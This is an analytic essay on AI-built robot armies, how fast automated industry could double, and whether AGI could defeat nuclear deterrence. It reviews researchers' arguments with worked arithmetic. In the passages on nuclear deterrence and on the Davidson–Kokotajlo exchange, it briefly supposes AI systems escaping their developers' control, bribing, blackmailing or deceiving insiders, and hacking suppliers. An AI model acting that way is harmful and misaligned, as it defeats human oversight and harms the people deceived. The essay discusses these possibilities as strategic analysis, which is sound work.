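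James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College goes further in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026). He argues that a military with humans even on the loop will lose, because its forces will be shattered the moment someone slows them down to intervene. In his scenario, thousands of swarms attack at once, each made up of thousands of drones. Most of the first few million drones are destroyed, but they report what hit them and from where, and millions more follow using that information. If a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 at the first of its ten targets, software reassigns the rest, and higher-level software can send reinforcements from another region.

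In Lacey's account, people still decide whether to start the war, although he would let the machines defend themselves without permission. Officers write the "commander's intent", a statement of goals and limits that might be tens of thousands of pages long. Lacey calls this humanity's last order because nobody would have time to give another. He thinks AI built specifically for war could fight this way even if general AI took decades to arrive.

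His evidence from current wars supports a weaker claim. He says the Pentagon's Maven system made targeting five times faster, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model made it a further ten times faster. These gains allowed more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. But if people still make the final decisions, as Admiral Cooper says, the campaign shows how much faster a military can become with humans in the loop.

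How much a human slows things down depends on the task. Lacey repeats a report that Israeli commanders had only 20 seconds to judge each target identified by the AI system Lavender. If a drone needs ten minutes to reach its target, a 20-second check adds about 3 per cent to the time. If a ship has 15 seconds to stop a missile, the missile would hit before the same check was finished.

Large numbers of drones are harder to supervise. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 10,000 drones would need nearly 56 hours, and a hundred officers would need more than half an hour. They could save time by approving whole groups of targets, but their approval would mean less as the groups became bigger and vaguer.

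The main alternative is a team of people and machines. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal (2024) expects such teams to be a key part of Western efforts to deter or win a major war against rivals who may match the quality of Western weapons and have more of them. Software would do the fast and repetitive work, and people would handle whatever the software was not prepared for. Scharre's example is an order that soldiers may defend themselves but must not start a war. A person can usually make sense of that, but he is not confident that an AI system would. Military Strategy Magazine also draws on experiments at the Army War College to question whether language models are suitable for high-level military planning in the near term.

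Lacey concedes that AGI systems may break down when they meet something outside their training data, and that a side that has lost most of its drones may refuse to give up. Human soldiers would then have to take and hold the ground.

Human-machine teams may eventually lose their advantage over machines alone. In chess, a strong player with a computer could for some years beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain little from human advice. War has no fixed rules, so human judgment will probably stay useful for longer. But better judgment may not make up for slower decisions. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went to "Terminators" whose decisions were worse but faster. The faster side might well win in missile defence and close combat between drones, but it is much less clear that it would win a campaign lasting months.

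### Rivals will build them

Hill and Gerras give three reasons to expect Russia and China to build empowered military AI. Both have shrinking working-age populations, so machines could make up for missing recruits. Their rulers have reason to fear their own armies, and an autonomous force might reduce the danger of a coup. The rulers also fear that the United States will build such AI first. Aschenbrenner adds that China could compete to build AGI. In the decade before he wrote, it built roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thinks it could steal American algorithms unless American laboratories improve their security.

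These are plausible motives, and China's army already writes about intelligentised warfare and shows off prototypes. But states often respond to a powerful new weapon without copying it. After the Second World War, most naval powers did not build fleets of large aircraft carriers. Horowitz found that they preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which could threaten a carrier at much lower cost. Similarly, many countries that could have built nuclear weapons relied on an alliance with the United States instead. More states would copy a robot army if it turned out to be cheaper than a carrier fleet, but nobody yet knows what a full one would cost.

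The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If Russia and China build these forces partly out of fear of the United States, an American programme gives them more reason to do so. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer that nobody raced and each races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If robot armies also present a trust dilemma, rivals will probably build them when they believe that everyone else will, and Hill and Gerras's advice to lead the way would strengthen that belief.

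### A state that wants to stay independent must build them too

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. For example, a country of 60 million people might have a modest economy, an army of human soldiers and a few nuclear-armed submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. Its much larger neighbour might have several million autonomous drones and ground robots that could destroy the smaller country's army in a week, but no way to find the submarine at sea.

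If a stronger neighbour threatens to occupy its capital, a smaller country with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy several of the neighbour's cities. Winning the land battle would not remove that threat. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one that wants extra territory.

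His real example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny fraction of its wealth but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly said on 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on even technologically very powerful states. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could destroy the nuclear forces first.

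The neighbour might instead seize only an uninhabited island. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to destroy cities over that, and the neighbour might be more willing to seize the island if no soldiers' lives were at risk. Fearon accepts that better conventional weapons could decide who controls marginal territory. The smaller country would therefore want a way to defend the island, such as mines, anti-ship missiles, jammers or piloted drones.

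The neighbour might also send tiny drones to sabotage power stations or kill officials, and deny responsibility. A large robot army would do little to stop such attacks. The country would instead need good detection, guards and spare transformers.

The argument therefore needs a further premise, that no other affordable defence would protect the state. This is probably false for many countries with secure nuclear weapons, at least when their survival is at stake. For countries without them, whether it is true depends on their geography and allies, and on whether new technology favours attack or defence.

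Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to hit. Weisiger likewise expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even stronger. Both extrapolate from weapons like those used in Ukraine. Their predictions may be less reassuring for a small country with no room to retreat than for a large one.

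A state could also try to stop a rival from getting far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI. This would require good intelligence and the means to damage a rival's AI projects, but not a robot army. It would also be risky, since a state might retaliate against sabotage or attack first to prevent it.

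Needing a robot army is different from needing defences against one. Even the Pentagon, which wants a large autonomous force, asked for nearly as much money to defend against drones as to buy them. These defences may have to be highly automated, because nobody could approve each shot against thousands of incoming drones. A country might therefore need autonomous weapons without needing a robot army. Interceptors around a power station cannot occupy a neighbour's capital, so they give the neighbour less reason to build more weapons of its own.

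Building the larger force could make a state less secure. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence promised a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would raise the risk of war between great powers. A rival that expected to be helpless in two years would have a reason to attack now. They also warn that racing states could lose control of their own AI, in which case winning would not keep them independent.

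The argument is stronger for the United States than for most countries, because nuclear threats and defences at home do less to protect its distant allies. To defend them against a rival with a robot army, it might need a large autonomous force it could send abroad, or it might help them build strong defences before a war began.

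## How fast a robot force could be built

A robot army has to be built in factories, so how fast those factories can produce robots largely determines how long a state's rivals have to respond. Some researchers expect production to speed up enormously in an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows faster and faster once robots can build more robots and factories. They usually measure this speed by the doubling time, which is how long a stock, such as the number of robots, takes to double.

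### From human workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three phases in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the first phase, AI directs human workers. It watches them through phones or other sensors they wear, advises them in real time and improves how the whole factory runs. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instruction would double workers' output, that better management would triple it again, and that people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would give roughly ten times as much physical production before robots replaced anyone.

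The tripling is probably too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, cites data showing that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces only about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than an average one. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps, since the rest reflect factors such as location and pricing.

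In the second phase, robots replace the workers. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network of factories can reproduce itself even though no single robot does.

The third phase is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. Smaller objects are quicker to make, just as bacteria reproduce faster than large animals. Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains to set a rough speed limit. Because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, they think robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison shows that complicated things can reproduce that fast, but these animals are very different from a factory that makes missiles.

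### How long the first doubling would take

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology, once AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

Davidson and Hadshar prefer to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce their own value. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce about $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think AI control could make the factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the estimate to a year or less.

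Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive per hour as the average worker, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories within weeks, at great expense, so they lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI might also replace the human engineers and managers who could account for half a robot's cost. In the main text they estimate that the first doubling would take about a year, although they end the appendix with "a few years".

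Binder reaches a similar figure from more detailed data. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates from these tables which mix of industries would grow fastest if machines did all the work and their owners reinvested everything.

In the simplest version of this calculation, machines worth *K* produce new machines worth *aK* each year, after replacing whatever wears out. The stock then grows at rate *a* and doubles every 0.69/*a* years. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) puts *a* at 0.59 for factories running at an emergency pace, allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, so the doubling time is 1.2 years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of output and extra factories would have nobody to staff them.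 An automated economy would double about every 20 months if people still consumed half of what it produced.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder, among others, with suggesting their first method. Both estimates also assume that machines can do all the necessary work. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

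Even with full automation, growth would start slowly, because today's economy makes too few machine tools and too little metal. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. In its model, with half of output reinvested and an average construction delay of about six months, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Robots multiply sooner because they start from such a small number. In the emergency-pace version of the model, their number reaches about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. A rival would therefore probably have several years' warning before the leader's whole industrial base became much larger.

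Growth could then accelerate. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the history of other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes about six weeks. This assumes robot makers keep learning at the same rate over a vast expansion, which nobody can check in advance.

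### What factories make now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates current robot production and extends recent trends to 2031. Most of its 2031 figures are far too high to be a single year's output. Drone production, for example, has been doubling every 33 months. At that pace, it would rise from 16 million in 2025 to about 73 million in 2031. The paper gives 312 million, which is roughly the total number that would have been built by then.

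| Type | Built in 2025 | Yearly output in 2031 on the same trend | Denain and Rivière's figure for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 16 million | 73 million | 312 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 108 million | 593 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 12 million | 24 million |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 66 million | 75 million |

The totals overstate how many machines a state could send to war at one time, since attack drones destroy themselves and the counts include civilian models. The humanoid trend is also unreliable because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

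Denain and Rivière also consider a sudden surge in demand at the end of 2027, with human managers and workers still running the factories. They think that by the end of 2030 the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year without hitting especially hard limits, and that 300 to 500 million is physically plausible. Even at 500 million a year, the billions of drones that Aschenbrenner imagines would take several years to build. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The scenario *AI 2027* has a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, which is slightly above that range.

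### What a head start is worth

Suppose two states have industries of equal size that grow with the same doubling time *T*, but one starts growing earlier by a time *L*. Once both are growing, the leader's industry is 2^(*L*/*T*) times the size of the follower's.

| Doubling time | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 year | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
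| 6 months | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 months | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| 1 month | 64 to 1 | 4,096 to 1 | About 17 million to 1 |

Whether a short lead in AI becomes a decisive lead in force therefore depends mainly on the doubling time, *T*. If robots attacking dug-in defenders still needed the traditional numerical advantage of three to five to one, the leader would need a head start of 19 to 28 months if *T* were a year, but only seven to ten weeks if it were a month. At the speeds that Binder and Forethought expect at first, a six-month lead would leave the two forces fairly similar in size.

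That could change if growth accelerated. In the example above, where the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, a six-month lead gives the leader a 1.4 to 1 advantage for the first few years. By the time the leader has 512 times its original stock, the follower has 128 times, so the ratio has risen to 4 to 1. A government that expected this might feel pressure to act while the forces were still close in size.

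The ratio also leaves out quality. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill suggest in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology. If output doubles every year, a one-year head start would give a country twice its rival's output. But the 30-year lead is much less certain than the doubling, because new weapons also need testing and training, and even the coalition's large technological lead in the Gulf War depended on Iraqi mistakes for its effect.

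A state also has to decide when to stop building factories and start building weapons. Suppose one state puts half its output into weapons from the beginning, and its output doubles every 20 months. After four years, it has made weapons worth about five years of its original output. Another state reinvests everything for three years, doubling its output each year, and then makes only weapons in the fourth. It ends up with about eight years' worth, but it has no new weapons for the first three years. In Binder's model, too, whatever a planner ultimately wants, the best plan over a long enough period is to expand general industrial capacity first and switch production at the end. So the state that makes the most weapons in the early years might not end up with the most.

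### What could lengthen the doubling time

Construction time matters more as growth gets faster. If the economy doubles every *T* and a factory takes time *B* to build, the economy grows by a factor of 2^(*B*/*T*) before the factory makes anything, so existing machines have to be that much more productive to sustain the same growth rate. To double every month, machines would have to produce about eight times their own value each year if construction were instant, and about 530 times if it took six months. Doubling every month would therefore require much faster construction as well as better robots.

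Minerals look like a smaller obstacle. Mining is about 1 per cent of US output. Binder calculates that if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed two to three times as much equipment per tonne, the growth rate would fall only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. But his figures cover the world's deposits, and a state under blockade could run out of one essential metal while other countries had plenty.

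Energy is a tighter limit. Expanding the economy fourfold would use up most of the world's oil. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), an automated economy could double in about seven months using fossil fuels, or about 17 months using today's solar panels. Binder also sketches a very lightweight solar power system that could reproduce itself in weeks, with panels meant to last only a year. It would depend on solar cells that no company yet makes at scale, and he accepts that chips and robots might then become the bottleneck.

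Chips may be a bottleneck much sooner. In the comments on Binder's first essay, one reader suspected that the most advanced chips would limit growth because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that his tables might hide a shortage within a larger sector. He also relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible values span four orders of magnitude. If each robot needed a thousand times more computing power than he assumes, growth could slow substantially. A shortage of advanced chips would affect simple drones less, because they can use older chips that are easier to make in large numbers.

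Batteries are unlikely to limit drone production. Denain and Rivière put world battery production at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If a small drone needed 0.2 kilowatt-hours, half a billion of them would use 5 per cent of that. Propellers and possibly chips would run short first. Humanoids are harder to make because each needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's whole supply of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Current production of servo motors, which drive the joints, would be enough for about 4.5 million. Denain and Rivière think a 10-to-30-fold increase in reducer production by 2030 is plausible if demand surges.

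Some tasks might be impossible to automate. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that when every step of a process depends on the others, one step that still needs people can prevent explosive growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take more than four years. His reply works if many people can learn the remaining task quickly, but it is less convincing if the task requires a few thousand specialists who take ten years to train.

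A state at war would also convert the factories it already had. During the Second World War, American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year and fighter production 2.8-fold, so output doubled roughly every six and eight months respectively. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives a similar range, four to eight months, for an automated economy that redesigns its production methods around cheap robot labour. Ford recently converted a large Kentucky plant from petrol cars to electric ones in eight to ten months. But conversion gives only a one-time boost, because a car factory can become a tank factory only once. Synthetic rubber, which the United States had to start almost from nothing, took four years. American and European production of artillery shells has grown only about 1.7-fold a year since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so explosives might hold back a drone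 force even if drones were plentiful.

### American AI and Chinese factories

The lead calculation assumes that both states start with equal industries, but in the early 2020s China accounted for close to 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing by value and the United States for about 17 per cent. If the follower's industry is twice as large, the leader needs a head start of one full doubling time to match it. A six-month American lead in AI would therefore be too short to make up for China's larger base if the doubling time were a year, but several times longer than needed if it were a month.

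China might also double faster. Denain and Rivière think Chinese companies could build a robot factory in six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, while equivalent projects elsewhere typically take two years or more. Chinese suppliers, assemblers and customers are often in the same industrial clusters, so they can improve designs quickly. China's makers of four-legged robots, led by Unitree, sell basic models for less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating*, Arthur Kroeber, a researcher on the Chinese economy, compares the government to a huge venture capital fund. It subsidises fierce local competition in its chosen industries and accepts large losses on most of its bets.

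Small differences in growth rate compound. Suppose the United States starts a year earlier but doubles its industry every 15 months, while China doubles its own every 12. If the two industries were equal at the start, China would catch up five years after the American start. If China's were twice as large at the start, the United States would never overtake it.

Better AI could instead give the United States the shorter doubling time, by designing better factories and running them more productively. The United States could also draw on its allies' industries. Still, Davidson and MacAskill take seriously the possibility that authoritarian states lose the race to AGI but win the race for industrial dominance. Forethought has also discussed whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. On these numbers, China gains if factories double about once a year, while the United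 States gains if they double every month or two and China's AI is still half a year behind.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a leading country that pulls ahead economically without attacking anyone. In his model, an economy that starts at size *Y₀* reaches *Y₀*/(1 − *kY₀t*) after time *t*, where *k* is a constant. An economy twice as large has twice the growth rate, so the largest eventually produces nearly everything.

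Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise its share above half.

Davidson finds copying a more serious problem. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by directing production in places like Germany. German engineers could then take the new robots apart. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban very profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow everyone else only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely case is that a group such as the United States and its allies, which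 already produce more than half of world output, shuts out authoritarian states.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagreed in the replies to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that people copy technology at human speed. If the leader's progress ran at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of normal progress, and its rivals would finish copying a product long after it was obsolete. He had made a related argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which he later said contained a big mistake, but he still relied on its section about leaks and spies.

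Davidson answered that rivals would have their own AI, perhaps only months behind the leader's, to help them copy. Companies that the leader needed might also help the rivals. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, could refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait six months to deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because much of ASML's knowledge is in its employees' heads or on machines with no internet connection.

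Much of the disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo is about how quickly a stock of factories and equipment could double. Davidson considered a single company that acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. To pass the $400 trillion or so owned by everyone else, its stock would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. If the stock took a year to double, it would reach less than $2 trillion. After the exchange, Davidson thought the company's chances were better than he had first estimated but would still bet against it. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence to make factories multiply much faster, and gave more than a 5 per cent chance that it could develop nanotechnology within three months.

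Sam Winter-Levy again pointed to nuclear deterrence, arguing that the United States cannot dominate Russia even though the American economy is already about 15 times as large. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to destroy its rivals' ability to retaliate.

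## Whether robot forces could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country whose robot army won every land battle could still face nuclear retaliation. Some writers think AGI-built forces could remove that danger with a disarming strike, which destroys a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains why such a strike is close to impossible today. An attacker does not know where all the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers are, and its missiles are not fast and accurate enough to destroy every silo before the defender fires back.

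Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that whether AI can change nuclear deterrence matters more for global security than its effects on economies or conventional armies.

### How AGI might disarm a nuclear state

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make a disarming strike possible. In *Situational Awareness* he expects better sensors to find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would then slip into the rival's territory, sabotage its nuclear forces and attack its chain of command. Missile defences would stop any missiles the rival still launched, since robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each one.

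His evidence on missile defence is Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. That rate is excellent against ordinary explosives, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, about three would still have got through and exploded.

Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, makes a longer case that does not depend on superintelligence. The scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when AI does most of the software and engineering work in weapons programmes. Engineers already understand most of the necessary technology, such as surveillance satellites and interceptors in space, but building enough of it costs too much. AI would make it far cheaper. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt this, and that either would need two to five years after gaining a big enough lead in AI.

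Missile defence is essential to Pimpale's scenario because even a well-planned strike would probably miss some nuclear weapons. The United States has only 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. The scenario would need thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space.

The scenario also works best against a country that suspects nothing, since in peacetime most mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. A worried government could send more of them out within days. An attacker would therefore want to build its forces in secret, but it would gain nothing from secret forces unless it actually fought a nuclear war. If it built them openly, the rival might give in without a fight, or might use the warning to protect its weapons. Pimpale accepts that the ability to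 retaliate is usually easier to preserve than to defeat, but expects the side with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the other side can invent new ones.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the most detailed argument on the other side. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from current systems to superintelligence. He writes that AGI would free its owner from nuclear deterrence only if it provided either a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he considers both unlikely.

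His main objection to the disarming strike is that nobody could test it. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at almost the same moment, on the first attempt, against an enemy trying to disrupt them. AGI could run better simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about the enemy's weapons and procedures that nobody could check before the war itself. A leader could not know whether the risk of failure was 5 per cent or 50, and failure might mean losing several cities.

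A defender could also make the attack harder, even without AGI of its own. It could build decoys, which cost much less than real launchers and force the attacker to find and destroy many more objects. Fearon cites Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who argues that picking out the real weapons from a flood of sensor data may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. The defender could also move its launchers at random, so that no amount of intelligence could predict their routes. But random movement doesn't protect a launcher that a sensor can follow continuously, so it works best when combined with decoys and hiding places.

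Fearon recommends stricter air-gapping, which means keeping computers physically separate from outside networks, to protect against hacking. He adds that a cyberattack on communications would disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. Even with air gaps, an AGI might bribe, blackmail or deceive people inside the system. Fearon doubts that nuclear weapons would be among a country's five biggest problems if AGI could brainwash its leaders, and he says he does not know what the country could do in that case.

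Another weakness of missile defence is that nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by ballistic missile. In 2015, a television "leak" that most Western observers thought was deliberate revealed a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) interprets it as a response to American missile defences and counterforce weapons. Russia has also developed Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can stay in the air for a very long time. Fearon mentions that bombs could also be smuggled into the enemy's country. He notes that if AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, missile submarines could move to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

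These responses could themselves be dangerous. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) concludes that the missile's effect on stability is ambiguous. The missile might reassure Russia that it could always retaliate, but if Russia launched it early in a crisis to protect it, other countries might think an attack had begun. Fearon also accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new risks and a costly arms race.

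At a RAND workshop in 2017, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group that included a prominent AI researcher disagreed, because learning systems are easy to fool with misleading inputs and states could use that weakness to hide their launchers. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the workshop is poor evidence of what AI can now do. But the argument about deception may still hold, because better AI can also design better deceptions.

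In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that humans speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we may assume any capability the laws of physics allow, we cannot prepare for it and have little left to discuss. His case is strong against the idea that an attacker could be highly confident of success, but weaker as a guarantee that an attack would fail. A reckless government might attack without being confident.

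### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker that is very likely to destroy any one launcher can still have poor odds of destroying a whole arsenal. If it has an independent probability *p* of destroying each of *n* hidden launchers, its chance of destroying all of them is *pⁿ*. With ten launchers and a 95 per cent chance against each, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 50 launchers, the attacker needs a 99 per cent chance against each for about the same odds.

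| Hidden launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | About 60% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 99% | About 60% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 50 | 99.98% | 99% | 0.01 |

To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 50 launchers, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 5,000. The defender could offset even that reliability by building more launchers or good decoys. A single surviving launcher may also be very destructive, since one submarine can carry many missiles with several warheads each.

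How good the odds need to be depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. If waiting is safe, attacking makes sense only when the value of disarming the rival is greater than

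(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If we ignore *I* for simplicity, then at π = 0.6 disarming the rival would have to be worth two-thirds of what the attacker would lose in retaliation. It is hard to think of a gain worth two-thirds of a country's major cities. At π = 0.99, the gain would have to be worth only about 1 per cent of that loss, which a ruthless government might accept. The attacker therefore needs to be nearly certain of success, but it can't be that sure of its estimate of π without realistic tests.

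Missile defence could help an attacker a great deal if only a few weapons survived the first strike. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all and escaping retaliation. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead, defences with a 90 per cent chance of stopping it raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation to about 95 per cent. If each survivor fires four warheads, the chance is about 84 per cent, assuming the defences stop each warhead independently. These figures support the Cold War worry that even a thin missile defence could make a first strike tempting.

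These calculations assume that failures are independent, but many would have a common cause. If the attacker's software mistook one kind of decoy for a launcher, it would probably make the same mistake everywhere.

Correlation between the attacks makes complete success more likely and failure much worse. Suppose the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers. If the attacks are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the attacks either all succeed or all fail, that chance rises to 99 per cent, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 50 launchers survive. The average number of survivors is half a launcher in both cases.

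That might attract an attacker, but only if the 99 per cent figure is correct. Tests against the attacker's own submarines and mock launchers would reveal ordinary breakdowns, but might not reveal a countermeasure that the enemy was saving for a war. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has one, and it would halve the attacker's success rate against every launcher, the chance of destroying them all falls from about 60 to about 54 per cent. More importantly, there is a 10 per cent chance that about 25 launchers survive.

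A defender's weapons can also share a weakness. If all its launchers depend on the same communications system, an attacker might disable them all by defeating that system. This is a good reason to keep several kinds of weapon with separate communications. Most large nuclear powers already divide their weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so an attacker would need several different breakthroughs at once.

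### Whether deterrents only buy time

A deterrent that works today might not work after a few years of very fast technological progress. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time to develop its own AI and better ways to protect its weapons. In the Cold War, new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to adapt. If the United States had acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to attack.

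The essay agrees with much of Fearon's argument about first strikes. It gives a low probability to disarming a major power solely by destroying its weapons, because decoys are cheap. It is also sceptical of a complete missile defence. It estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile from space would take more than 1,600 interceptors, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If the number of interceptors needed rose in proportion to the number of missiles, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a disarming strike, but not a large arsenal launched in full.

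The essay gives more weight to the possibility that a leading state would never need to attack its rival's nuclear weapons. It could use its economic and conventional strength to demand one concession after another, none of them worth a nuclear war. The danger is that nobody knows which demand would provoke a nuclear response. The leading state could also use AI to persuade the rival's leaders that resistance was hopeless, though the essay expects the rival's own AI advisers to offer some protection.

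The essay concludes that the United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent, even though China has only about 600 warheads, because China's own AI would help it adapt. Russia has far more warheads but little AI industry, so the essay predicts that its economy and non-nuclear influence will shrink until it is vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was. It concludes that small nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure.

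The Soviet example only partly supports this. The cost of the arms race may have contributed to the collapse, but the country also had severe political and economic problems. North Korea's government has survived decades of poverty and isolation, and Fearon points out that American pressure has not even persuaded it to stop developing nuclear weapons. A country in long-term decline might still lose allies and influence, but that is very different from losing its independence to a robot army.

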